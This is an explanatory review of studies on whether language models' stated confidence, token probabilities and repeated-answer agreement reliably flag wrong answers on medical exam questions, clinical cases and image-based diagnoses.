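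If GPT-4o gave 1,000 answers, about 110 would be wrong. A doctor who checked every answer below the best cut-off for stated confidence would read about 384 answers and find 81 of the errors. With the best cut-off for token probability, the doctor would read about 283 and find 96. Both cut-offs were chosen on the same questions used to test them, so they would probably do somewhat worse on new questions. For GPT-4o, token probability was better mainly at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, since the Brier scores were nearly the same (0.10 for stated confidence and 0.09 for token probability).

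### GPT-6 Sol

All these models are now at least a generation old, and medical calibration figures for newer ones are scarce. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) provides some for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, tested in September 2026. Comparable medical results for the Claude Fable 5 series or Gemini 4 do not seem to exist yet.

GPT-6 Sol had to give every option a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The table shows the probability it gave the option it chose, using its default amount of reasoning. In PubMedQA, the model judges what the evidence in a research abstract supports, and in DiagnosisArena, it chooses the most likely diagnosis for a published case from four options. The last column shows the share of all answers that were both wrong and given with a stated confidence of 90 per cent or more.

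| Questions | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | ECE | AUROC | Confident errors (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetaMedQA (1,373 exam questions) | 82.7 | 97.3 | 0.146 | 0.801 | 13.1 |
| PubMedQA (500 abstracts) | 78.2 | 92.3 | 0.141 | 0.732 | 10.4 |
| DiagnosisArena (915 cases) | 82.4 | 90.8 | 0.084 | 0.768 | 6.3 |

The model was overconfident on all three sets. In each row, the share of confident errors is smaller than the ECE, so the ECE is not a lower bound on that share at this cut-off, even for a real, overconfident model.

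An ECE of 0.146 looks worse than any result in the study by Boie and colleagues, but MetaMedQA is an unusual exam. The correct choice is "None of the above" for 115 of its questions and "I don't know or cannot answer" for another 162, including 100 about an organ that does not exist. On the other 1,096 questions, GPT-6 Sol was right 94.6 per cent of the time. Its average confidence on those must have been at least 96.6 per cent, whatever it stated on the rest, so it was overconfident on them by between 2 and 5.4 percentage points.

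Most of GPT-6 Sol's errors, 148 of 237, were on the 162 unanswerable questions. It chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 14 of these questions. The prompt did not warn the model that some questions might be unanswerable. In earlier work by Griot and colleagues, such a warning raised GPT-4o's success on these questions from 3.7 per cent to between 44 and 52 per cent. A hospital could add that warning to its prompts at no cost, but it is unknown whether it would also make GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence match its accuracy better.

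GPT-6 Sol stated a confidence below 90 per cent on 93 of its exam answers, and 57 of those were wrong, so a figure that low was a useful warning. But it stated 90 per cent or more on its other 180 wrong answers. Turning off the model's reasoning lowered accuracy and average confidence by about two percentage points each, and left the ECE practically unchanged at 0.145.

Token probability also lost its advantage over stated confidence. With reasoning off, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho could compare the two on the abstracts and the cases. Stated confidence had the higher AUROC on both, at 0.786 against 0.560 for the abstracts and 0.728 against 0.670 for the cases. It was also better calibrated. This was an exploratory analysis of one model, and the software returned too few token probabilities to repeat it on the exam questions. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that the results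 of Bentegeac and colleagues hold for newer models.

### Is medicine unusual?

Stated confidence does not seem to be especially unreliable in medicine. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private, non-medical multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books, and facts no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The prompt defined 25 per cent confidence as a random guess among the four options.

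Boie and colleagues also tested several of these models. GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.067 on these questions and 0.063 on the medical ones, and GPT-5-mini had 0.091 on both. GPT-5 was much less accurate on these questions, at 76.6 per cent, so its confidence must have been lower on the harder questions by roughly the right amount. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best calibrated model on the medical questions, had an ECE of 0.110 here, worse than every version of GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.198. A model's calibration rank on a medical exam is therefore a poor predictor of its rank elsewhere.

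*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) compares subjects using the stated confidence of 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions, the same data to which Cacioli applied the validity screen. The average AUROC was highest for applied and professional subjects (0.750), which include law, medicine and accounting, and lowest for formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). Cacioli suggests that professional questions often depend on a specific remembered fact, so a model may have a clearer signal of whether it can recall the answer. In a formal problem, a series of plausible steps can end in a wrong answer.

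This is only mildly encouraging for medicine. Cacioli found that subjects in the same group were no more alike than subjects in different groups, so the result for the whole group may not hold for medicine. Medical questions also draw on natural science, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.485, about chance, compared with 0.889 on the professional questions. These figures measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and not calibration.

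On other tasks, the newest models are sometimes overconfident and sometimes underconfident. *EarthRecord* (2026), which tests AI agents on satellite imagery, found underconfidence on questions that the agents could answer by calculation. GPT-6 Sol's average stated confidence on these questions was 88 per cent, and it got 93.9 per cent right. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 71 per cent confidence and got 94.2 per cent right. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), Claude Fable 5 was also underconfident on an easy chart-reading quiz, with an average confidence of 89.3 per cent and an accuracy of 97.1 per cent.

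Models can be far too confident on very hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. Its average estimate was 61.7 per cent, but it settled only 10.3 per cent. Letting the model pick the problems would exaggerate its overconfidence, because it was more likely to pick problems whose difficulty it underestimated. But the medical exams show the same general pattern. Stated confidence varies less with difficulty than accuracy does, so models tend to look underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones.

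### Does accuracy predict calibration?

More accurate models tend to be better calibrated, although researchers have stressed exceptions in several papers. The 15 models tested by ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank similarly on accuracy and ECE, with a rank correlation of 0.81, although they emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. The correlation is 0.43 in the medical study by Boie and colleagues, but six models are too few for that figure to mean much. Some of this relationship is automatic, because a model that always states high confidence gets a lower ECE just by being right more often.

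A less accurate system can be better calibrated. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho mainly study Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each answer option and writes no text. On MetaMedQA, Jev was right 74.8 per cent of the time, 8 percentage points less often than GPT-6 Sol, but it was better calibrated, with an ECE of only 0.063. This did not make it more useful for choosing which answers to accept. Both systems were right about 94 per cent of the time on the half or so of their answers with the highest confidence.

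Accuracy is a weaker guide to discrimination. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both answered 95.1 per cent of Cacioli's questions correctly, but their AUROCs were 0.806 and 0.731. Cacioli also examined how AUROC improves from one version of a model to the next. Gemma 4 31B corrected 83 per cent of the confident errors made by the older Gemma 3 27B, but stated confidence in the rest barely fell. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35 per cent of Opus 4.1's confident errors, but average confidence in the rest fell from 89 to 81 per cent. Both changes would help a doctor, but only the fall in confidence makes the remaining errors easier to spot.

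### What exam questions leave out

All the results so far on medical questions come from multiple-choice tests. OpenAI's o1 got 61.9 per cent of the DiagnosisArena cases right with options and 31.1 per cent without them. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of two small models that answer questions about medical images, adds that answers in a clinic can be partly right or more or less specific, so it is unclear what a confidence of 80 per cent refers to. Even with options, the two small models' stated confidence was no better than chance on a set of harder questions that need several steps of clinical reasoning.

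Exam writers also decide which facts to include. When they give the patient's age, the relevant test results and everything else needed to answer the question, they have already done much of a doctor's work. In practice, the right response may be to ask another question or order a test, but ordinary exams don't offer that option. GPT-6 Sol's results on the unanswerable questions suggest that stated confidence could be much worse calibrated when information is missing.

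Most of these questions have been public for years, so models may have seen the answers in training. That would raise their accuracy on the exam but not with new patients. If a model's stated confidence stayed near 95 per cent in both settings, it would look better calibrated on the exam than it would be in a clinic.

Exams also count every error equally. Misremembering the year of a vaccination programme and recommending tetracycline in pregnancy each count as one wrong answer. A model could have a low ECE on a whole exam and still be badly overconfident on the few questions where a mistake would injure someone.

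## On clinical cases, is stated confidence or repeated agreement the better guide?

A patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and a model answers "appendicitis". Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) calculate three confidence figures for this answer in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*. The average token probability is 76 per cent. The agreement score is 67 per cent, because 10 of 15 repeated replies name appendicitis. The model's stated confidence is 60 per cent.

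Each figure depends on how it is calculated or interpreted. The word "appendicitis" splits into three tokens with probabilities of 0.32, 0.97 and almost 1. Once the model has written "append", the rest of the word is nearly certain, so the last two probabilities are weak evidence about the diagnosis. Averaging the three gives 0.76, but multiplying them gives 0.31. Of the five replies that disagreed, three named acute gastroenteritis and two viral gastroenteritis. Treating these as one diagnosis leaves the agreement score at 67 per cent but lowers the entropy from 1.24 to 0.92 bits. The stated figure is also ambiguous. The model's reply gives it as the "uncertainty" of the answer, which could mean only 40 per cent confidence.

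Neither stated confidence nor repeated agreement has been consistently better in studies that measured both on the same cases. Agreement has mostly been better at separating right answers from wrong ones when the model had the whole case. Stated confidence did slightly better on doctor-patient dialogues that the model saw only in part.

### Cases revealed in steps

Most tests of medical confidence give the model everything it needs at the start. Ren and colleagues instead revealed each case in six steps, from 1 per cent of the information (one exchange or one sentence) through 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent to the whole case. At each step, the model gave a diagnosis in its own words. The 583 cases came from three datasets:

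- DDXPlus supplied 171 synthetic patients, whose records GPT-4.1 turned into dialogues.
- MediTOD supplied 231 doctor-patient dialogues.
- MedQA supplied 181 cases from medical licensing exams, with the answer options removed.

The researchers compared 27 ways of measuring confidence. Ten used token probabilities. Thirteen used agreement between replies, and five of those also used token probabilities. The other four relied on the model's own assessment. Three of these prompted the model to state a figure, and one asked it repeatedly whether its answer was true. All 27 could run on Llama 3.1, but only 11 could run on GPT-4.1, because the rest need access to the model's internals.

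Accuracy rose fairly steadily as the models saw more of each case, and stated confidence rose with it. For GPT-4.1, the correlation between average stated confidence and accuracy over the six steps was at least 0.98 on every dataset. For the agreement score, the correlation was 0.83 on the exam cases but only 0.36 on MediTOD and 0.11 on DDXPlus. Correlations were also much lower, between 0.27 and 0.59, when GPT-4.1 was asked for its five best guesses, each with a stated confidence, instead of one.

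These correlations are easy to overrate because each is calculated from only six points and could be perfect even if stated confidence barely rose. AUROC better measures how well confidence scores separate right diagnoses from wrong ones. The table shows the AUROC for the best method of each kind.

| Model and cases | Token probability | Agreement | Stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, DDXPlus | 0.593 | 0.652 | 0.670 |
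| Llama 3.1, MediTOD | 0.560 | 0.628 | 0.636 |
| Llama 3.1, MedQA | 0.766 | 0.685 | 0.641 |
| GPT-4.1, DDXPlus | not available | 0.622 | 0.682 |
| GPT-4.1, MediTOD | not available | 0.593 | 0.628 |
| GPT-4.1, MedQA | not available | 0.667 | 0.642 |

With both models, stated confidence did better than agreement on both sets of dialogues and worse on the exam cases. The gaps range from 0.008 to 0.060, and the paper gives no margins of error for them, so the smaller ones could well be due to chance. Ren and colleagues also picked the best method of each kind using the same cases they used for the comparison. This favours agreement, which had eight methods to choose from on GPT-4.1 against three for stated confidence, so the lead of stated confidence on the dialogues is slightly more impressive. Still, no figure for stated confidence reached 0.70.

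### Why missing information matters

Agreement measures how likely a diagnosis is compared with the other diagnoses the same model might give. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, so the replies ought to vary. But flu is so common in training text that the model may output "flu" nearly every time. The agreement score would then be high even though nobody could make a diagnosis from a fever alone. Stated confidence can at least take into account how little information the case contains.

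Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) viewed agreement more favourably in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*. Their system interviews a simulated patient, orders tests and then makes a diagnosis. They ran it five times on each of 551 cases drawn from hospital records and measured how similar the five diagnoses were. This similarity had an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.747 for token probability. They did not ask the model to state its confidence as a figure. Their nearest equivalent was a count of hedging words, which had an AUROC of 0.792 when they applied it to the model's reasoning.

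This test used a temperature of 0.01, at which a single reply would hardly vary. But a consultation has up to ten turns, and a small difference early on can lead to different questions and medical tests. Repeating the whole consultation can therefore show variation that repeating only the final question would miss.

Zhang and colleagues also withheld the medical history from the simulated patient, which then made up its symptoms. Accuracy fell from 90.6 to 70.2 per cent. Agreement also fell sharply, and its AUROC was 0.875. Token probability and hedging changed much less, and on pneumonia cases both signals rose while accuracy fell.

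The apparent contradiction with the fever example may come partly from a difference in set-up. In the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, every repeat started from the same incomplete text, but the simulated patient could invent a different history each time, so the diagnoses may have varied partly because the evidence did. A hospital that reran a fixed set of notes would be closer to the fever example, and could get the same unsupported diagnosis five times.

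### Stated confidence in a consultation

In a further test, Ren and colleagues found that stated confidence was also the least stable of the three signals they compared. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase one or two exchanges from a DDXPlus dialogue and added the paraphrase to the end. The patient said nothing new, but the standard deviation of Llama 3.1's stated confidence was 48 per cent of its average, or about 29 points for a patient with an average of 60. The equivalent figures were 24 per cent for the agreement score and 15 per cent for the average token probability.

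*Calibration Is Not Enough* found that stated confidence was very steady when only the instruction changed. That test kept only replies with the same meaning, whereas in the clinical cases some of the variation may come from changes in the diagnosis. The added text was also part of the patient's account, so a model might reasonably treat it as new evidence.

Ren and colleagues then used each signal to decide when a simulated doctor should stop asking questions. The doctor gave a diagnosis once confidence passed a threshold.

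| Signal | Average utterances | Correct diagnoses (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability | 5.2 | 24 |
| Agreement | 18.0 | 30 |
| Stated confidence | 25.0 | 36 |

Stated confidence gave the most accurate diagnoses but needed the longest consultations. These results depend partly on the thresholds. With a higher threshold, the doctor using repeated agreement would also have asked more questions and might have been as accurate.

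The wording of the request for confidence could matter more than the choice between stated confidence and repeated agreement. Ren and colleagues propose MedConf, a method that looks up the expected findings for a diagnosis and has the model mark each one as supported, missing or contradicted before it states its confidence. For the patient with stomach pain, two of the eight findings for appendicitis were supported (nausea and fever). The other six, including pain in the lower right of the abdomen, were missing. The model then stated a confidence of 30 instead of 60.

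MedConf beat the best agreement method in all six rows of the AUROC table, with scores from 0.672 to 0.796. In the consultation test, it reached the same 36 per cent accuracy as ordinary stated confidence, using about 18 utterances instead of 25. However, its inventors tested this new method on their own benchmark, and the paper lists its AUROC as 0.722 in one place and 0.772 in another for what appears to be the same test. The idea is still sensible, because the checklist makes the model account for information the patient has not yet given.

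### Counting replies or measuring their similarity

An earlier comparison, which Ren and colleagues cite, gave the models complete cases and favoured agreement more clearly. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on three sets of open-ended questions: licensing-exam questions without their answer choices, 200 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and 105 scenarios written for the study. Physicians graded the answers. Each model answered every question 15 times, and the researchers measured agreement in two ways.

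One measure was the agreement score, which used GPT-4 to identify matching replies. The other was the average similarity between the replies' sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when the replies have similar meanings.

Embeddings were better for ranking, with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.79, depending on the model, compared with 0.66 to 0.74 for counting. One likely reason is that embeddings measure how far apart two answers are, while a count treats "pneumonia" and "bronchitis" as no closer than "pneumonia" and "broken rib".

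The embedding figures were poorly calibrated, however, because nearly all of them fell between 0.8 and 1.0. Suppose eight of 15 replies gave "pneumonia" and seven gave "bronchitis". Counting would give 0.53, but the embedding similarity might still be 0.9, since both are chest infections. Anyone who took that as a 90 per cent chance of being right would be badly misled. Counting gave figures much closer to the actual accuracy.

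Stated confidence was too high for nearly every model and setting. It was also usually worse than agreement at ranking answers, although it was better for diagnosis with Llama 3. It was more informative in GPT-4 and Llama 3 than in the older GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so agreement's advantage may have been partly due to the age of the models.

Agreement was generally a better guide to diagnosis than to treatment. On treatment questions, the best agreement method for each model had an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.75. A case normally has one correct diagnosis, but several drugs may be acceptable. If a model's replies are split between two reasonable drugs, the agreement score falls even though neither answer is dangerous. The answer key may also accept only one of them.

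The choice of embedding model can change the result even when the replies stay the same. When Ren and colleagues tested GPT-4.1's replies to the DDXPlus cases, similarity had a correlation of 0.79 with accuracy using a general embedding model, but only 0.12 using one specialised in medicine. Zhang and colleagues found that 63 per cent of their cases scored 0.85 or more with one embedding model and 74 per cent with another. A score of 0.85 therefore has no fixed meaning, and a hospital would have to work out what it implies for its own system.

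### Combining the two on ultrasound cases

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, tested whether stated confidence and repeated agreement work better together. They took 94 multiple-choice cases from the website of the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each had ultrasound images, sometimes with other scans, and a short note giving the patient's age, sex and main complaint or history. Four models answered every case 20 times at a temperature of 1, stating a confidence from 0 to 100 per cent with each answer.

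The combined score works as follows:

1. For each option, count how many of the 20 replies chose it.
2. Average the stated confidence of those replies.
3. Multiply the count by the average and divide by 20.
4. Take the option with the highest result as the answer, and that result as its confidence.

If 12 of 20 replies choose option A with an average confidence of 80 per cent, A scores 12 × 80 ÷ 20 = 48. If the other eight choose B with an average of 90 per cent, B scores 36. The answer is then A, with a confidence of 48 per cent. That confidence is the agreement score (0.6) multiplied by the average stated confidence for A (80 per cent), so it can never be higher than either.

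The table shows the AUROC of each signal, with its 95 per cent interval in brackets. Stated confidence is the figure from the model's first reply.

| Model | Stated confidence | Agreement score | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 (0.439–0.625) | 0.790 (0.682–0.897) | 0.826 (0.731–0.920) |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 (0.613–0.826) | 0.740 (0.631–0.848) | 0.767 (0.668–0.866) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.706 (0.602–0.810) | 0.668 (0.562–0.775) | 0.676 (0.568–0.785) |
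| GPT-4o | 0.597 (0.491–0.703) | 0.577 (0.464–0.689) | 0.629 (0.509–0.749) |

Agreement was clearly a better guide than stated confidence only for Gemini 3 Pro. Its agreement score was a good guide, while its stated confidence was practically no better than chance. For the other three models, the two signals were within 0.04 of each other, with stated confidence slightly ahead for two of them, but differences that small mean little with 94 cases.

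The combined score had the highest AUROC for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its lead over the better of the two separate signals was at most 0.036. Han and colleagues also devised it after seeing the data, which makes a good result on these cases more likely, so it needs testing on new ones. The comparison with stated confidence is slightly uneven too, because they judged stated confidence against the first reply, but agreement and the combined score against an answer chosen from all 20 replies. Claude's accuracy rose from 48.9 per cent on the first reply to 55.3 per cent with the most common answer.

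Other work with medical images shows that stated confidence depends heavily on the model and the task. In *Diagnosing Rare Genetic Diseases From Facial Images Using Visual Prompting*, stated confidence was only weakly related to whether the diagnosis was correct. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a medical model that gave the same confidence figure 96 per cent of the time on tissue images. Gemma 3 reached an AUROC of about 0.70 on those images.

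### Ranking and calibration can favour different signals

The ultrasound study also measured calibration. The table gives the ECE of each signal and adds an entropy score, which is 1 when all 20 replies agree and 0 when they are spread evenly over the five options.

| Model | Stated confidence | Agreement score | Entropy score | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.208 | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.122 |
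| GPT-5 | 0.176 | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.098 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.340 | 0.304 | 0.266 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 0.468 | 0.413 | 0.377 | 0.356 |

For GPT-5, the agreement score ranked answers slightly better than stated confidence did but was worse calibrated. Gemini's entropy score was better calibrated than its agreement score (0.119 against 0.168) but ranked answers slightly less well (0.779 against 0.790).

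Much of the improvement in calibration probably comes from lowering the scores. Four matching replies out of five give an agreement score of 0.80 but an entropy score of 0.69. The combined score is lower still whenever stated confidence is well below 100 per cent. All four models were too confident on these cases, so almost any method that lowered the scores would have reduced the ECE. On questions where a model is underconfident, the same multiplication would make its calibration worse.

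The ECE values are also uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for GPT-5's combined score is 0.074 to 0.211, which includes the 0.176 for its stated confidence. Even the best signal for GPT-4o was off by about 36 percentage points. That model repeated its answers consistently, but its most common answer was right in only 47 per cent of cases.

Agreement among repeated answers can overstate accuracy in newer reasoning models too. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found this with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on clinical problems where a familiar line of reasoning leads to the wrong answer.

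If the goal is only to rank complete cases from most to least doubtful, agreement is the safer first choice. In the ultrasound study, it was clearly better than stated confidence for Gemini 3 Pro and not clearly worse for any other model. It is also far slower, since one GPT-5 reply to an ultrasound case took 71 seconds on average and 20 replies took about 29 minutes. Han and colleagues suggest that about ten repeats are enough, but ten still took GPT-5 about 16 minutes per case. Running the repeats at the same time would shorten the wait but not reduce the computing. Stated confidence comes with the first reply, so it is worth recording even when agreement is the main signal.

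## Which medical hallucinations do the two checks catch, and which do they miss?

A consistency heatmap catches wrong answers that change when the question is repeated, and stated confidence catches those that the model rates low. Neither catches a wrong answer that the model repeats with high confidence, such as "tetracycline" given five times out of five at 95 per cent confidence. A calibration plot can show roughly how many of the answers marked "95 per cent" are wrong, but it can't identify which ones.

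### Sorting errors by rewording the question

Kim, Gal and colleagues, who argue that only confident errors should count as hallucinations, sort a model's errors by whether rewording the question helps. Their test works like this:

1. Ask the question. If the answer is right, there is no error to sort.
2. Ask again in other wordings that add no hints, with other instructions and with other settings for randomness.
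3. If any reply is right, the error is a "semantic illusion".
4. If no reply is right but at least one expresses doubt, the question counts as "expressed uncertainty" and not as a hallucination.
5. If every reply is wrong and none expresses doubt, the error is a "confabulation".

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's.

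Suppose a model recommends tetracycline for the pregnant patient with suspected Lyme disease. If it recommends amoxicillin when the question is worded differently, the error is a semantic illusion, and a heatmap that includes that wording will have a broken row. If it confidently recommends tetracycline however the question is worded, the error is a confabulation and the row will be solid.

However, the heatmap misses only consistent errors, and some confabulations don't produce a solid row. For example, a model could give a different wrong date each time someone asks for a birthday, and the heatmap would easily catch that.

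"Confabulation" means almost the opposite in research on semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues use it for arbitrary errors, such as the inconsistent answers about sotorasib's target. Kim, Gal and colleagues would call those answers a semantic illusion, because some of them are right. So a paper that reports good detection of confabulations may be about the errors a heatmap catches or the ones it misses.

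The test's rules also produce some odd results. If a model first writes "I don't know" and then answers correctly under another wording, the question counts as a semantic illusion, and so as a hallucination, although the user saw a warning. If the model first gives a confident wrong answer and then expresses doubt in only one of its later replies, none of which is correct, the question counts as expressed uncertainty, although a doctor who asked once would have seen no doubt.

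### Ten rewordings and 14 methods

About ten rewordings of each question are enough for fairly stable labels. Kim, Gal and colleagues used 30 wordings of each question and found that labels based on ten agreed well with labels based on all 30 (a kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Adding wordings can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so any count of confabulations is an upper limit.

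Using fewer than ten wordings can be misleading, because the right answer is often rare even when the model can produce it. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma 3 12B answered only 17 per cent of the wordings correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B only 13 per cent. If each wording were an independent try at those rates, none of five wordings would get the right answer 39 to 50 per cent of the time, and none of ten would 16 to 25 per cent of the time.

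Seven of the 14 published methods that the researchers re-tested use some measure of the model's uncertainty to detect hallucinations. The table shows the average share of each kind of error that those seven missed. For the last column, the sorting test included an extra instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know". The detectors saw only the original question in both cases.

| Kind of error | Missed (%) | Missed, with doubt invited in the sorting test (%) |
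| --- | --- | --- |
| Confabulation | 34.2 | 50.4 |
| Semantic illusion | 35.6 | 35.9 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 22.9 | 30.8 |

The detectors tended to be best at finding expressed uncertainty, which a reader can often see without a detector. The seven methods varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points, so many individual methods will not follow this pattern.

Inviting the model to express doubt cut confabulations from 36 to 4 per cent of the errors and raised expressed uncertainty from 2 to 32 per cent. Part of that change follows from the rule that one doubtful reply is enough for an error to count as expressed uncertainty. The detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations, which the model asserted even though it was allowed not to answer.

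Methods that look for doubt in the model's wording were the best at finding expressed uncertainty and the worst at finding confabulations. Methods that use the model's internal activations were the best at finding confabulations. Each type included only two to four methods, but the result makes sense because a confident wrong answer contains no written sign of doubt. Confabulations were also hard to correct. The seven uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30 per cent of the semantic illusions they detected but only 4 per cent of the confabulations. Methods that look up outside information corrected about 20 per cent.

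All of this evidence comes from two small models answering general-knowledge questions. Nobody seems to have applied the full test to medical questions, so we don't know what share of medical errors rewording would correct. But some medical studies have repeated the same questions often enough to find errors that persist.

### Medical errors that repeat

In *Performance of ChatGPT-4 as an Auxiliary Tool*, Morales Morillo, Iturralde Fernández and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, now an old model, on 30 questions about X-rays in orthodontics. They asked each question 30 times on the ChatGPT website in March 2025, starting a new chat every time. Two experts used published guidelines to grade the 900 short answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

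| Grades over 30 repeats | Questions |
| --- | --- |
| All correct | 7 |
| All partly correct | 4 |
| All incorrect | 4 |
| Mixed | 15 |

Of the 15 questions that got the same grade every time, fewer than half had correct answers. The same grade doesn't always mean the same answer, since a model can be wrong in several ways. But two of the four questions that ChatGPT always got wrong were yes-or-no questions, including whether to take X-rays at the end of orthodontic treatment, so its 30 answers to each were probably much the same. Another question got 29 wrong answers and one correct one, so a heatmap with five or ten columns would very likely have shown only wrong answers.

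Consistency across repeated questions was a better sign of a correct answer in psychiatry. In *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, Hanss, Sarma and colleagues (2025) asked three older OpenAI models 150 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. GPT-4 gave the same answer all ten times on 90 per cent of the questions it got right at the first attempt and 25 per cent of those it got wrong. For GPT-4o, the figures were 82 and 26 per cent.

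GPT-4 was completely consistent on about 119 questions and got six of them wrong. Of the other 31 or so, it got 18 wrong. A psychiatrist who looked up only the inconsistent answers would have found three quarters of the errors by checking about a fifth of the questions. They would have missed the other six errors because GPT-4 was as consistent on those questions as on many it got right.

These figures might differ in an ordinary heatmap, because Hanss and colleagues listed the model's previous answers in each new prompt. They did this to encourage variation, but it could also have encouraged the model to repeat itself.

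Stated confidence caught practically nothing in the same study. GPT-4o's confidence averaged 82.0 on questions it got right and 81.8 on those it got wrong. The researchers asked for the figure before the model answered, so it measured confidence about the question rather than in a particular answer.

Consistent errors are more common on questions that resemble a familiar case but have a different answer. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* uses 100 such questions, written by its authors. In one, a patient with no brain takes an anticoagulant, a drug that can cause bleeding in the brain, and the tempting wrong answer is a brain bleed. In another, about taking blood pressure on an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 falsely claimed that special cuffs exist for measuring it on the forehead.

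The researchers ran each question 15 times and changed the patient's age by up to ten days between runs. DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate model at 52 per cent, o1 got 48 per cent, and five physicians averaged 66 per cent. The models' answers agreed with one another far more often than they were right. These models date from 2024 or the first weeks of 2025, and newer ones may avoid some of the traps. The results show that consistent errors can be common, but the questions are deliberately unlike everyday practice, so they don't measure how common such errors are in a clinic.

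Some apparent consistent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the physicians were marked wrong, and on eight of those DeepSeek-R1 matched the key in at most four of its 15 runs. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer every time will be marked wrong every time. The researchers argue that a faulty key would have made the model's answers vary instead, which may be true when a question is ambiguous.

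### When the right answer is not on offer

Multiple-choice exams nearly always include the right answer, but a doctor may ask about a list of diagnoses that doesn't contain the real one. Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, 2026) tested how 12 models handle a missing right answer, using 1,680 questions about medical images. They made two versions of each question. One kept the right answer and added the option "None of the options is correct". The other replaced the right answer with that option, which became the correct choice.

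Adding the option lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Replacing the right answer lowered it by 12.3 to 32.7 points, from a starting accuracy of only 34 to 47 per cent. If the models' uncertainty had been a useful warning, it would have risen by a similar amount. Average uncertainty rarely rose, and for some models it fell.

The study compared eight measures of uncertainty, including the agreement score and semantic entropy but not stated confidence. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 32.7 points of accuracy, the ECE of its agreement score rose by 32.8 points, which suggests that its answers agreed with each other about as much as before. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B was an exception, losing 15.6 points of accuracy while the ECE of its agreement score rose by only 2.5 points, so its answers must have become much less consistent.

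Agreement among repeated answers to the original question partly predicted which correct answers would become wrong after the "none" option was added, with an AUROC of 0.77 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 Mini. When that option replaced the right answer, the AUROCs were only 0.59 and 0.56. A hospital could therefore learn something from repeating a question, but not enough to tell whether its list of diagnoses is missing the real one.

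The measures also worked worst where the models made the most mistakes. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 69 per cent of the MRI questions right, and its uncertainty was best at separating right answers from wrong ones on those questions. It got 32 to 34 per cent right on microscope images of tissue and on endoscopy images, where no measure had an AUROC above about 0.60.

In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) did ask models how confident they were. They tested 12 older models on MetaMedQA, the exam they created with missing and unknowable answers. GPT-6 Sol later did badly on the same exam. The 12 models consistently failed to recognise the limits of their knowledge, and gave confident answers even when the right option was absent.

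Newer models recognise more of these questions. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) compared the small GPT-4.1 nano with the much stronger GPT-5.5 on the same exam.

| | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (%) | 56.4 | 84.9 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 79.7 | 91.2 |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Missing answers recognised (%) | 19.1 | 67.8 |
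| Unknowable answers recognised (%) | 25.9 | 56.2 |

GPT-5.5's ECE of 0.062 is a low average over the whole exam, but the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was still high. Questions with missing or unknowable answers make up a fifth of the exam and about half of the model's errors.

GPT-6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.5 but identified only 9 per cent of the unknowable questions. Differences in the prompts probably explain much of the gap. The GPT-5.5 prompt also required the model to state whether it needed more information, which may have hinted that a question might have no answer.

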